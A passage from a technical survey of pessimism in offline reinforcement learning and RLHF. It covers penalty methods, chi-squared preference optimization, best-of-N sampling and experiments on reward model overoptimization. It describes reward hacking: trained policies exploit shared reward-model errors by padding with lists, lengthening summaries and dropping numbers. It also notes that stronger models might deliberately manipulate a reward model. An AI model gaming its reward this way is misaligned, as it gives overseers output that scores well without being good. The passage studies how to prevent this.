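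A bottleneck is the component whose improvement would help most, so the finding doesn't show what percentage of failures bad value estimates cause. The components also interact. A policy that follows the gradient closely makes better use of an accurate value function but also exploits the errors of an inaccurate one, so better policy extraction could make pessimism more important.

The length of the task matters too, and *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) proposes reducing the effective horizon. With one-step targets, a reward 1,000 steps away affects the first value estimate only after passing through about 1,000 bootstrapped updates. If each target instead adds up 50 steps of rewards before it uses an estimate, the number falls to 20, so estimation errors have fewer chances to accumulate even though the task is just as long.

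### Removing the penalty

The most direct test of pessimism is to train without it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* does this with NEUBAY, an algorithm that maximizes the average return over an ensemble of learned models, which is the Bayesian objective described earlier. Its policy has memory, so it can infer during an episode which model best fits its surroundings.

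Something still has to control overestimation, and NEUBAY does it mainly with long simulated paths. If a path has H steps, the target for its first action adds up H simulated rewards and uses the critic's estimate only at the end. Let ε be the error of that final estimate and δⱼ the error that remains after the j-th update. The error at the start, measured against the policy's value in the learned model, is then at most

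$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\delta_j+\gamma^H\varepsilon,$$

where j = 0 is the update for the first action. With γ = 0.99, a final estimate that is too high by 1,000 adds up to 951 to the first value after 5 steps, but only about 6 after 512 steps. This is a different remedy for the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues found. They made the final estimate lower, while NEUBAY makes it count for less.

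However, the model's errors accumulate along a simulated path. To limit this, NEUBAY uses 100 models, normalizes the signals inside them, and ends a path when their disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. MOReL also stops at uncertain points but assigns them the lowest possible reward. NEUBAY instead uses the critic's ordinary estimate for the value of the remaining steps, so its uncertainty measure limits the length of the path without lowering any value. On most of the tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of simulated paths lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

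The researchers then put a penalty back in and changed nothing else. The penalty is proportional to the disagreement between the models, and the columns show its weight:

| Tasks | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
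| AntMaze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

NeoRL is a second benchmark, with data from more deterministic policies. The Adroit and AntMaze rows leave out tasks with scores of zero. A small penalty made almost no difference on D4RL locomotion, and a large one hurt performance on all four groups. Shortening the paths hurt performance more. When the paths ended at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset instead of the maximum, the D4RL locomotion average fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values were far above the actual returns.

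This comparison shows that good average performance doesn't require an explicit penalty. But it puts the penalty at a disadvantage, because the researchers tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty and didn't retune them for each penalty weight. The averages also obscure large gains from adding a penalty on some datasets, from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper medium and from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper random. ATAC did well on Hopper medium without any useful reward, which fits the view that pessimism is especially valuable when the trajectories in the data end at a fall.

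Against other algorithms, NEUBAY had the highest mean score on seven of 33 datasets, and three of these leads were statistically significant. It did best with low-quality data or moderate coverage:

- On 11 low-quality datasets, it was among the best methods on five.
- On seven datasets of medium quality with moderate coverage, it was also among the best on five.
- On 15 datasets with narrow coverage, it was among the best on only three.

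Its D4RL locomotion average was 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best penalized method. In AntMaze it averaged 28.8 over all six datasets, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based method. The researchers used the true environment to tune two settings for each dataset, as the competing papers commonly do, so these scores have the same bias as those in the previous section.

A defender of pessimism can reply that NEUBAY is still cautious in other ways. It never simulates beyond the level of uncertainty in its data, it mixes in recorded transitions, and it trains its memory very slowly, which the researchers say helps limit overestimation. They describe a large share of recorded data as soft regularization. They also suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical. A hospital would have a further reason to restore it, because a Bayesian policy may experiment on patients.

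Earlier successes without a penalty mostly relied on broad data. The NEUBAY paper cites ordinary online algorithms that did well when trained on 50 million transitions from an Atari agent's training, or on data from agents trained to explore. An optimistic version of MOPO did well on the random HalfCheetah dataset but worse on other D4RL tasks. ADM-v2, a 2026 method, simulates entire episodes and keeps an uncertainty penalty. Its longest simulations helped most when the penalty was strong and could hurt performance when it was weak.

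## Theorems on pessimism about learned reward models

Most of the datasets so far contained a reward for each step, but a language model's answers don't come with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model on these comparisons, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model stays fixed while the language model trains, the language model is learning offline, with the comparisons as its dataset.

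### Comparisons as an offline dataset

The prompt x is the state, the response a is the action, and the language model is the policy. Most of the theory treats a whole response as one decision, so there is no bootstrapping. Overestimation can still arise because optimizing the policy favors responses whose scores are too high by chance.

The policy before this training is the reference policy, π_ref, and in the standard setting it writes both responses in each comparison. The usual assumption about people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

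$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}}.$$

If one response is worth 1 more than the other, people choose it 73% of the time, and if it is worth 3 more, 95% of the time. Adding the same amount to every response's reward changes nothing, so comparisons can only reveal differences in reward. Maximum likelihood picks the reward function r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable. The policy then maximizes

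$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r(x,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}\Big],$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, with weight β, is meant to keep the policy near the responses that people compared. The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

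As training continues, the policy increasingly produces responses that the reference policy rarely produced, and nobody labels them. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) note that collecting new labels during training reduces the problem but is often too expensive. They ask whether the comparisons contain too little information or existing algorithms use them poorly.

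*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a single unlucky label can mislead a reward model. In its example, one response is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. People compare the good response with one of the bad ones 1,000 times and with the other only once. The bad response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood places it infinitely far above the good one, because a larger gap always makes the recorded win more probable. No KL penalty can offset an infinite reward, so something else has to keep the scores finite, such as stopping the training early. The paper's remedy is to update the labels along with the model, replacing each recorded win or loss with a softer probability based on the model's own predictions. The model still learns from pairs with many comparisons and largely ignores pairs with few.

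### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), applies the pessimism principle directly. It assumes that the reward is linear in d known features, r(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a). For a language model, the features could be the outputs of its last hidden layer, held fixed.

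Let uᵢ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, and let Σ be the average of uᵢuᵢᵀ over the n comparisons. If the comparisons provide some information in every relevant direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true θ lies in the confidence set

$$\Theta=\Big\{\theta:\ (\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\le \rho^2\Big\},\qquad \rho = c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},$$

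where θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and c is a constant. The learner judges each policy by the worst θ in this set. If φ̄_π is the average of the features of π's responses, the low estimate is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\theta\cdot(\bar\phi_\pi-v)=\hat\theta\cdot(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-\rho\,\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)}.$$

The penalty has the same elliptical form as PEVI's, but it applies to the policy's average features. The learner therefore takes the worst case over whole reward functions, as Xie and colleagues do with value functions, and errors on different prompts can cancel.

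The vector v is a reference point that the user chooses. If every response has the same value for some feature, comparisons cannot identify that feature's coefficient, and with v = 0 every policy would get a huge penalty for an uncertainty that affects them all equally. Setting v to the features of a common response avoids this. ATAC similarly scores a policy by its advantage over the behaviour policy.

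If the true θ is in the set, the same argument as for PEVI shows that the loss against any comparison policy π is at most twice π's own penalty:

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\rho\,\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)}.$$

Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order in d, n and the coverage of the optimal policy.

The factor γ reflects how informative a label is. It equals 1/(2 + e^g + e^(−g)), where g is the largest reward gap the model allows between two responses. When one response is far better, it wins almost every comparison, so the labels give little information about the size of the gap. Raising g from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons the bound requires by almost 900.

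To show that the plain estimate can fail where the pessimistic one succeeds, Zhu and colleagues use four responses with two relevant features:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

People compare A with B in all but one of the n comparisons, and B with C in the last. A and B differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives a very accurate estimate of its coefficient, 0.1. The estimate of the first feature's coefficient, which is actually −1, depends entirely on the last comparison. People prefer B to C about 27% of the time, and the plain estimate of that coefficient is then positive. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward then chooses A or B, and its true reward is at least 1 lower than D's. More comparisons of A and B don't make this less likely.

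The pessimistic learner's loss shrinks like 1/√n. Its penalty for A and B stays large because both rely on the first feature. Its penalty for D goes to zero, even though D never appears in a comparison, because D's only feature is the one on which A and B differ.

A neural reward model doesn't satisfy the linear assumption. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for rewards that are nonlinear in the parameters, but it has an extra term that doesn't vanish with more data. Yang and colleagues use a set of return functions that doesn't require rewards to be linear, but finding the worst function in such a set is hard with large networks.

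### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalties that keep the policy close to the original model are a practical form of pessimism, and that their theorem gives a reason to use them. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this purpose.

Suppose the reference policy writes a particular response with probability 1/10,000. A policy that always writes it has a KL divergence from the reference of log 10,000, or 9.2, and a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. With a weight of 0.1, its KL penalty is 0.92 reward units and its chi-squared penalty is about 1,000. If all responses are equally good and the reward model's only error is to score this one 1 unit too high, the best policy under the KL penalty writes it 69% of the time, compared with 0.06% under the chi-squared penalty.

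The chi-squared penalty tracks the reward model's possible error more closely than the KL penalty does. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on reward differences under the reference policy. For another policy π, the average error can be about √C_π times as large, where C_π is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of π from π_ref. For the policy that always writes the rare response, C_π is 10,000, so an ε of 0.01 allows an error of 1. The KL divergence for such a policy is only the logarithm of C_π, so the possible error soon outgrows the KL penalty as the response gets rarer.

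Huang and colleagues show the consequences with one prompt and four responses. The reference policy writes the safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a common bad response otherwise. The safe response is worth 0.5, one rare response is worth 1, and the other two responses are worth 0. The learner considers only two reward functions, which differ in which rare response they rate at 1. With probability about 13.5%, neither rare response appears in the n comparisons. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one.

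No learner can reliably find the better rare response, but a learner should at least do about as well as the safe response. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy writes the worthless rare response 69% of the time and loses 0.34 compared with the safe response. The safe response's probability falls from 50% to 31%, even though the learner has thousands of comparisons that involve it. Huang and colleagues use the example to explain why training on preferences can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses, since both lose probability to a response that nobody compared.

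The failure depends on the penalty weight β. In the same example, β = 0.1 reduces the loss to about 0.01. But a larger β increases the loss on prompts with two common responses of nearly equal value, because the learner needs a small β to act on the difference. There, a KL-penalized policy can lose up to 0.28β even if the reward model is perfect. To keep that loss below 0.001, β must be at most about 0.0036. With that β, the policy avoids the worthless rare response in the example only if n is greater than about 10⁶⁰.

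Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which no value of β works well and the KL method's loss shrinks exponentially more slowly than that of their chi-squared method. These worst-case results rely on the learner choosing the wrong reward function when two fit equally well, and on a class of reward functions that all give their highest score to a response missing from the data. A neural reward model might give such a response a middling score.

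### Chi-squared preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the best KL-penalized policy, for which

$$r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}+Z(x).$$

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. Replacing the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model with the difference of these logarithms gives a loss that involves only the policy.

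Huang and colleagues apply the same method to a stronger penalty, β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. Write z for the ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x). Differentiating the penalized objective with respect to π(a|x), and absorbing constants into Z(x), gives

$$r(x,a)=\beta\,(z+\log z)+Z(x).$$

The z comes from the chi-squared part and the logarithm from the KL part. The KL part is necessary because a chi-squared penalty alone can set a response's probability to exactly zero, where the equation no longer holds. Its weight can be as small as the user likes without changing the guarantee. The resulting algorithm, χPO, maximizes

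$$\sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)}\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\,\phi(z_+)-\beta\,\phi(z_-)\big]\Big),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z,$$

where a₊ is the preferred response, a₋ is the rejected one and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Clipping limits the difference to twice the largest possible reward. Apart from clipping, the only change from DPO is the added z.

Suppose the reward estimated from the comparisons is 1 higher for one response than for another, whose probability stays the same. With β = 0.1, DPO can multiply the better response's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. χPO multiplies it by 8.8, because φ(8.8) = 8.8 + log 8.8 is about 11, which is 10 more than φ(1).

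The proof uses the fact that the learned policy π̂ is the best policy for the penalized objective under its own implied reward, β(z + log z). Ignoring constants, the learner can overestimate π̂ by √C_π̂ ε but subtracts a penalty of βC_π̂. The difference is at most ε²/(4β), however far π̂ has moved from the reference. With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, for example, it is at most 0.0625. For the comparison policy π, the penalty makes the estimate too low by about βC_π. Together these give

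$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}+\beta C_\pi+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The best β makes all three terms about equal, so the loss is of order ε√C_π. Since ε shrinks like 1/√n, the loss shrinks at the usual rate, and it depends on coverage of only the comparison policy. With a KL penalty, the overestimate has no similar limit, because the penalty can grow much more slowly than √C_π̂ ε.

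The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the best policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty, and that the rewards implied by the policies in the class have a limited range. Its bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is 7.4 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model, and it arises for the same reason that γ is small in pessimistic maximum likelihood.

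Choosing β is difficult because the best value depends on C_π, which the learner doesn't know. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n without that knowledge gives a loss of order C_π/√n. If C_π is 100, this bound is ten times larger than the tuned one, and matching the tuned bound takes a hundred times as much data.

C_π can also be very large for long responses, for the same reason that whole trajectories are hard to cover. If each token is chosen independently with a C of 1.1, a 100-token response has a C of about 13,800, and the guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

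People's preferences may also not follow any single reward. They might prefer a short answer to a detailed one, the detailed one to a funny one, and the funny one to the short one. For such general preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that coverage of a single policy isn't enough. A version of χPO that repeatedly trains against itself has a guarantee, but only under stronger coverage.

### A supervised loss as an adversary

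Another way to make DPO pessimistic is to add the ordinary supervised loss, which trains the policy to give high probability to the reference policy's responses. This imitation term can be derived from a game between the policy and a reward model.

According to Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues solves a game in which the policy faces an adversarial reward model, with a KL penalty included. The adversary looks for a reward function that fits the comparisons but gives the policy a low score relative to the reference policy. For any reward function r, let π_r be the best KL-penalized policy. By the identity behind DPO, π_r's expected reward minus its KL penalty is Z(x), and the reference policy's expected reward is

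$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}\Big]+Z(x).$$

Subtracting the second quantity from the first cancels Z(x) and leaves −β𝔼[log π_r(a|x)] plus a constant, where the average is over the reference policy's responses. Apart from the constant, this is the supervised loss scaled by β. Minimizing the policy's relative score, as the adversary does, therefore pushes the policy to keep the reference responses probable.

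The derivation lets the adversary choose a reward function first and then finds the best policy against it. Pessimism requires the opposite order, in which the learner chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. The two orders give the same answer under convexity conditions, which Huang and colleagues say don't hold for large language models. They prove that without these conditions, DPO with the supervised loss has no guarantee based on coverage of a single policy.

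The four-response example helps to show why. When neither rare response appears in the data, the two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well. The reference policy writes both rare responses equally often, so the added supervised loss has the same expected value for the two resulting policies, each of which favours one of the rare responses. If the class also contained the average of the two reward functions, which rates both rare responses at 0.5, the supervised loss would favour that average, and the policy would almost always write the safe response.

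### Best-of-N sampling

A system can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-N sampling, also called rejection sampling, it draws N responses from a base policy and returns the one with the highest score.

The method can't make any response more than N times as likely as under the base policy, so C_π is at most N if the base policy is the reference policy. With N = 100, a response with a base probability of 1/10,000 appears in the output at most about 1% of the time, however much the reward model overrates it. With N = 100,000, it appears almost every time if it has the top score. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so even the infinite score in the *Iterative Data Smoothing* example can't push a response's probability past this limit.

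The chi-squared penalty can also provide pessimism at this stage. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the mixed penalty makes no response more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under the reference policy, ignoring constants. A system could in principle sample from the best policy by drawing responses from the reference policy and accepting each with a probability proportional to the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it would need about 11 draws per accepted response. It would also need an estimate of Z(x) for each prompt, and the same problem of choosing β would remain.

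Xu and colleagues make the reward model itself pessimistic. Their method, PET, fine-tunes a reward model to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N(r)}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]+\omega\,\mathcal{L}(r),$$

where 𝓛(r) measures how badly r predicts the recorded choices and ω is its weight. The reward model lowers the scores of the responses that best-of-N selects, relative to those of the reference policy, but must still explain the comparisons. Among all best-of-N policies with the same N and base policy, the one that uses r to choose has the highest expected r. Sampling therefore finds the strongest opponent automatically, and PET needs to train only the reward model. If ω were zero, a reward model that gave every response the same score would be a solution, and best-of-N would simply reproduce the base policy.

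Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-N with the resulting reward model does about as well as best-of-N with any other reward model, provided the data cover the responses the other model selects. The guarantee doesn't extend to reinforcement learning on the same reward model. They also try this without a KL penalty, and the resulting policy can move much further from the reference than best-of-N can.

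### When a KL penalty is enough

Xu and colleagues object to the KL penalty for the opposite reason to Huang and colleagues. They argue that it makes a learner too cautious about good policies that are far from the data distribution, and that dropping it gives a tighter guarantee. Both criticisms can be right, because the KL penalty, like the proximal penalties described earlier, does not depend on how uncertain the estimates are. For example, if thousands of comparisons show that people prefer shorter answers, a policy that shortens every answer may have a large KL divergence even though its reward is well known.

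The chi-squared penalty can be too strong in the same way. In the earlier example with responses A to D, the reference policy never writes D, so a policy that always writes D has infinite chi-squared divergence. Pessimistic maximum likelihood can still recommend D because it uses the features. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier guarantees use finer measures of coverage that reflect the structure of the reward class, and that their techniques don't seem able to match those guarantees.

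The case against KL is also weaker when β stays fixed. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL-penalized policy makes each response at most e^(R/β) times as likely as the reference model does. That limit is 2.7 for R = β = 1, and about 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1. With enough comparisons, the learned policy will therefore approach the best policy for reward minus the KL penalty. Someone who has that goal, perhaps because they value the reference model's style, has less reason to replace KL. Huang and colleagues' lower bound applies to maximizing reward alone, which requires β to shrink as data accumulate.

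A learner can also combine KL with a separate form of pessimism. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 algorithm by Ye and colleagues that uses an uncertainty term and needs coverage of only one policy, even with general policy classes. They say that nobody can compute this term faithfully for a large language model. Such results show that KL is compatible with a single-policy guarantee, but the protection against rare, overrated responses comes from the extra pessimism.

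### Errors that all the labels share

All of these guarantees assume that people's choices depend only on the true reward and random noise. Suppose a cautious, correct answer is worth 1 and a confident, wrong one is worth 0, but confidence adds 2 to how good an answer seems. People then choose the wrong answer 73% of the time. With a million comparisons, maximum likelihood estimates the apparent difference very accurately, and the confidence set shrinks around the wrong reward function. Pessimism doesn't help, because the data leave almost no uncertainty about which answer people prefer on average.

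A penalty for moving away from the reference policy limits the damage even when the labels are wrong. But in χPO's theorem, the recommended penalty weight shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled comparisons. If many labellers make the same mistake, collecting more of their labels lowers the recommended penalty, and the policy can move further towards confident, wrong answers.

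## Experiments on reward model overoptimization

Researchers need to know the true reward to tell whether a policy is getting worse while its learned reward rises. Human judgements could supply it, but measuring a whole training run this way takes many labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people.

### A reward model in place of people

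The large model, called the gold model, has 6 billion parameters, and the experiment treats its scores as the truth. The design has four steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs. It always prefers the response with the higher gold score, so the labels contain no noise.
3. A proxy reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learns from 90,000 of these labels. The rest are for validation.
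4. Best-of-N sampling or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, optimizes the policy against the proxy. The gold model then scores the policy's responses.

Gao and colleagues measure the amount of optimization by the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-N sampling they use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score follows

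$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Both curves rise at first and later fall, while the proxy's own score keeps going up. For best-of-N the peak is at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples per prompt.

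They chose these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted best, which makes a good fit less impressive. However, they chose the best-of-N formula using data only up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

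### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance. Responses with a proxy score of 4 then have an average gold score of 2. Selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the average gold score, though only half as fast.

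The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They attribute β mainly to errors of this kind, which an uncertainty penalty would need to detect.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty didn't detect the reward model's errors. With PPO, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's weight, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. This fits Huang and colleagues' argument that KL divergence is a poor measure of the possible error, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings. They also found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N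 for the same improvement, so the same divergence represents different amounts of optimization in the two methods.

Fresh labels could correct the proxy during optimization. If developers train a new proxy k times at equal intervals over a total distance d, and α and β stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gain of βd log k in the gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but didn't test it.

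The design also leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Later versions of the experiment

DPO and related methods have no separate reward model, but they overoptimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to them, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length during training didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

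A much larger version of the gold-model experiment asks how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons, M. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the improvement in gold score is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

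where K is the permitted KL divergence. The fit explains 97% to 99% of the variation, and it holds for different proxy sizes and for noisy labels.

Their explanation treats each response's reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws is on average at most σ√(2 log(2M)) above the mean. If every response is relevant to the prompt, 1,000 comparisons can support an improvement of at most about 3.9σ, and a million can support at most about 5.4σ, which is only 38% more.

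K should therefore grow like log M. A smaller K wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The theorem gives an upper bound on improvement, so it explains why the gold score stops rising but not why it falls.

### Mean, minimum and variance

The deep algorithms for offline reinforcement learning often estimate uncertainty from disagreement between networks, and the same can be done with reward models. Suppose four reward models score two responses. Response A gets 2.1, 1.9, 2 and 2, and response B gets 4, 3.5, 0.5 and 4. The choice depends on how one combines the scores:

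| Rule | Response A | Response B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 3.00 | B |
| Median | 2.00 | 3.75 | B |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 0.50 | A |
| Mean minus 0.5 times the variance | 2.00 | 1.94 | A |

If B is a bad response that three of the models overrate, the minimum and the variance penalty avoid it. If B really is worth 4 and the third model is wrong, both methods give up 2 units of reward. The result also depends on the weight of the variance penalty. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, B would score 2.79 and win.

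Now suppose the third model makes the same mistake as the others and scores B at 3.8. B's minimum is then 3.5 and its variance is only 0.04, so all four rules choose B. No rule for combining the scores can detect an error that every model makes.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in Gao and colleagues' design. Each ensemble contained five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Human labellers typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, so Coste and colleagues ran the experiment both with perfect labels and with 25% of the labels reversed.

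The best-of-N experiments went up to N = 12,500. With perfect labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model, and with noisy labels by up to about 75%. Optimizing the ensemble's mean also gave gains of this size, so much of the improvement seems to come from averaging rather than pessimism. The clearest benefit of pessimism was that the gold score never fell with the minimum or the variance penalty, while it did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy.

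Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty of weight 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight twenty times larger, 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

Coste and colleagues also measured the variance across the five models' scores during PPO training. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy maximized the mean score, but rose by only about 20% under the variance penalty. A policy trained on the mean therefore moves towards responses whose scores are uncertain, as the theory of pessimism predicts. This measurement can't detect errors that all five models share.

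### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Coste and colleagues' five reward models all started from the same pretrained language model, and different seeds changed only the order of the data and the initial weights of the output layer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether more varied models would share fewer errors. They pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data. People supplied the preferences for two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant.

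Taking the minimum of several reward models' scores makes sense only if the scores have a common zero point, which training on comparisons doesn't provide. If one model scored everything 10 points lower than the others, the minimum would always be that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred around zero.

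The 25 models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest models on the Reddit task, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each scored 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half of the time. Models from the same pretraining run also scored each other's top responses too highly, which is a sign of shared errors.

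Ensembles of five models were better than single models, and the more varied ensembles were better still. With best-of-N sampling on the Reddit task, these were the percentages of prompts on which the chosen summary beat one from the initial policy:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models from different pretraining runs | 90% |

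Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards worked worse overall, while taking the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Their results differ from those of Coste and colleagues, possibly because they sampled at most 64 responses per prompt rather than 12,500, which gave the policy fewer chances to exploit an overrated response. The reward models may also matter, since more conservative rules did slightly better on the Reddit task when the models were smaller.

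Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further than best-of-N did, and some of them got worse according to a larger reward model while their training reward improved. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs. The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models used for training, so it could share their errors. Evaluation with a separate language model, not trained on those preferences, showed more cases in which further optimization made the policy worse.

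Even the most varied ensembles didn't prevent certain habits:

- **Assistant:** About 8% of the responses in the preference data contained lists, with no difference between preferred and rejected ones. After training against the ensemble, about half of the responses did.
- **Reddit summaries:** Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but training doubled the length of the policy's summaries. It also doubled the longest sequence they had in common with the original post.
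- **News summaries:** The reward was for factual consistency, and the policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them.

Every model in each ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles often estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Q-networks that share a target have a similar problem, although here the shared errors come from pretraining and the preference data.

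Other evidence suggests that disagreement within an ensemble is an unreliable measure of reward models' uncertainty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an ensemble's disagreement to choose which comparisons to label next, and did no better than by choosing at random.

### Training a reward model against its own choices

PET, the method of Xu and colleagues whose guarantee the previous section described, doesn't rely on disagreement. It starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats the following steps:

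1. Take a batch of comparisons from the dataset.
2. For each prompt, sample 64 responses from a base policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
3. Sample another response from the reference policy.
4. Change the reward model slightly to lower the score of the first response relative to the second, while still predicting people's recorded choices.

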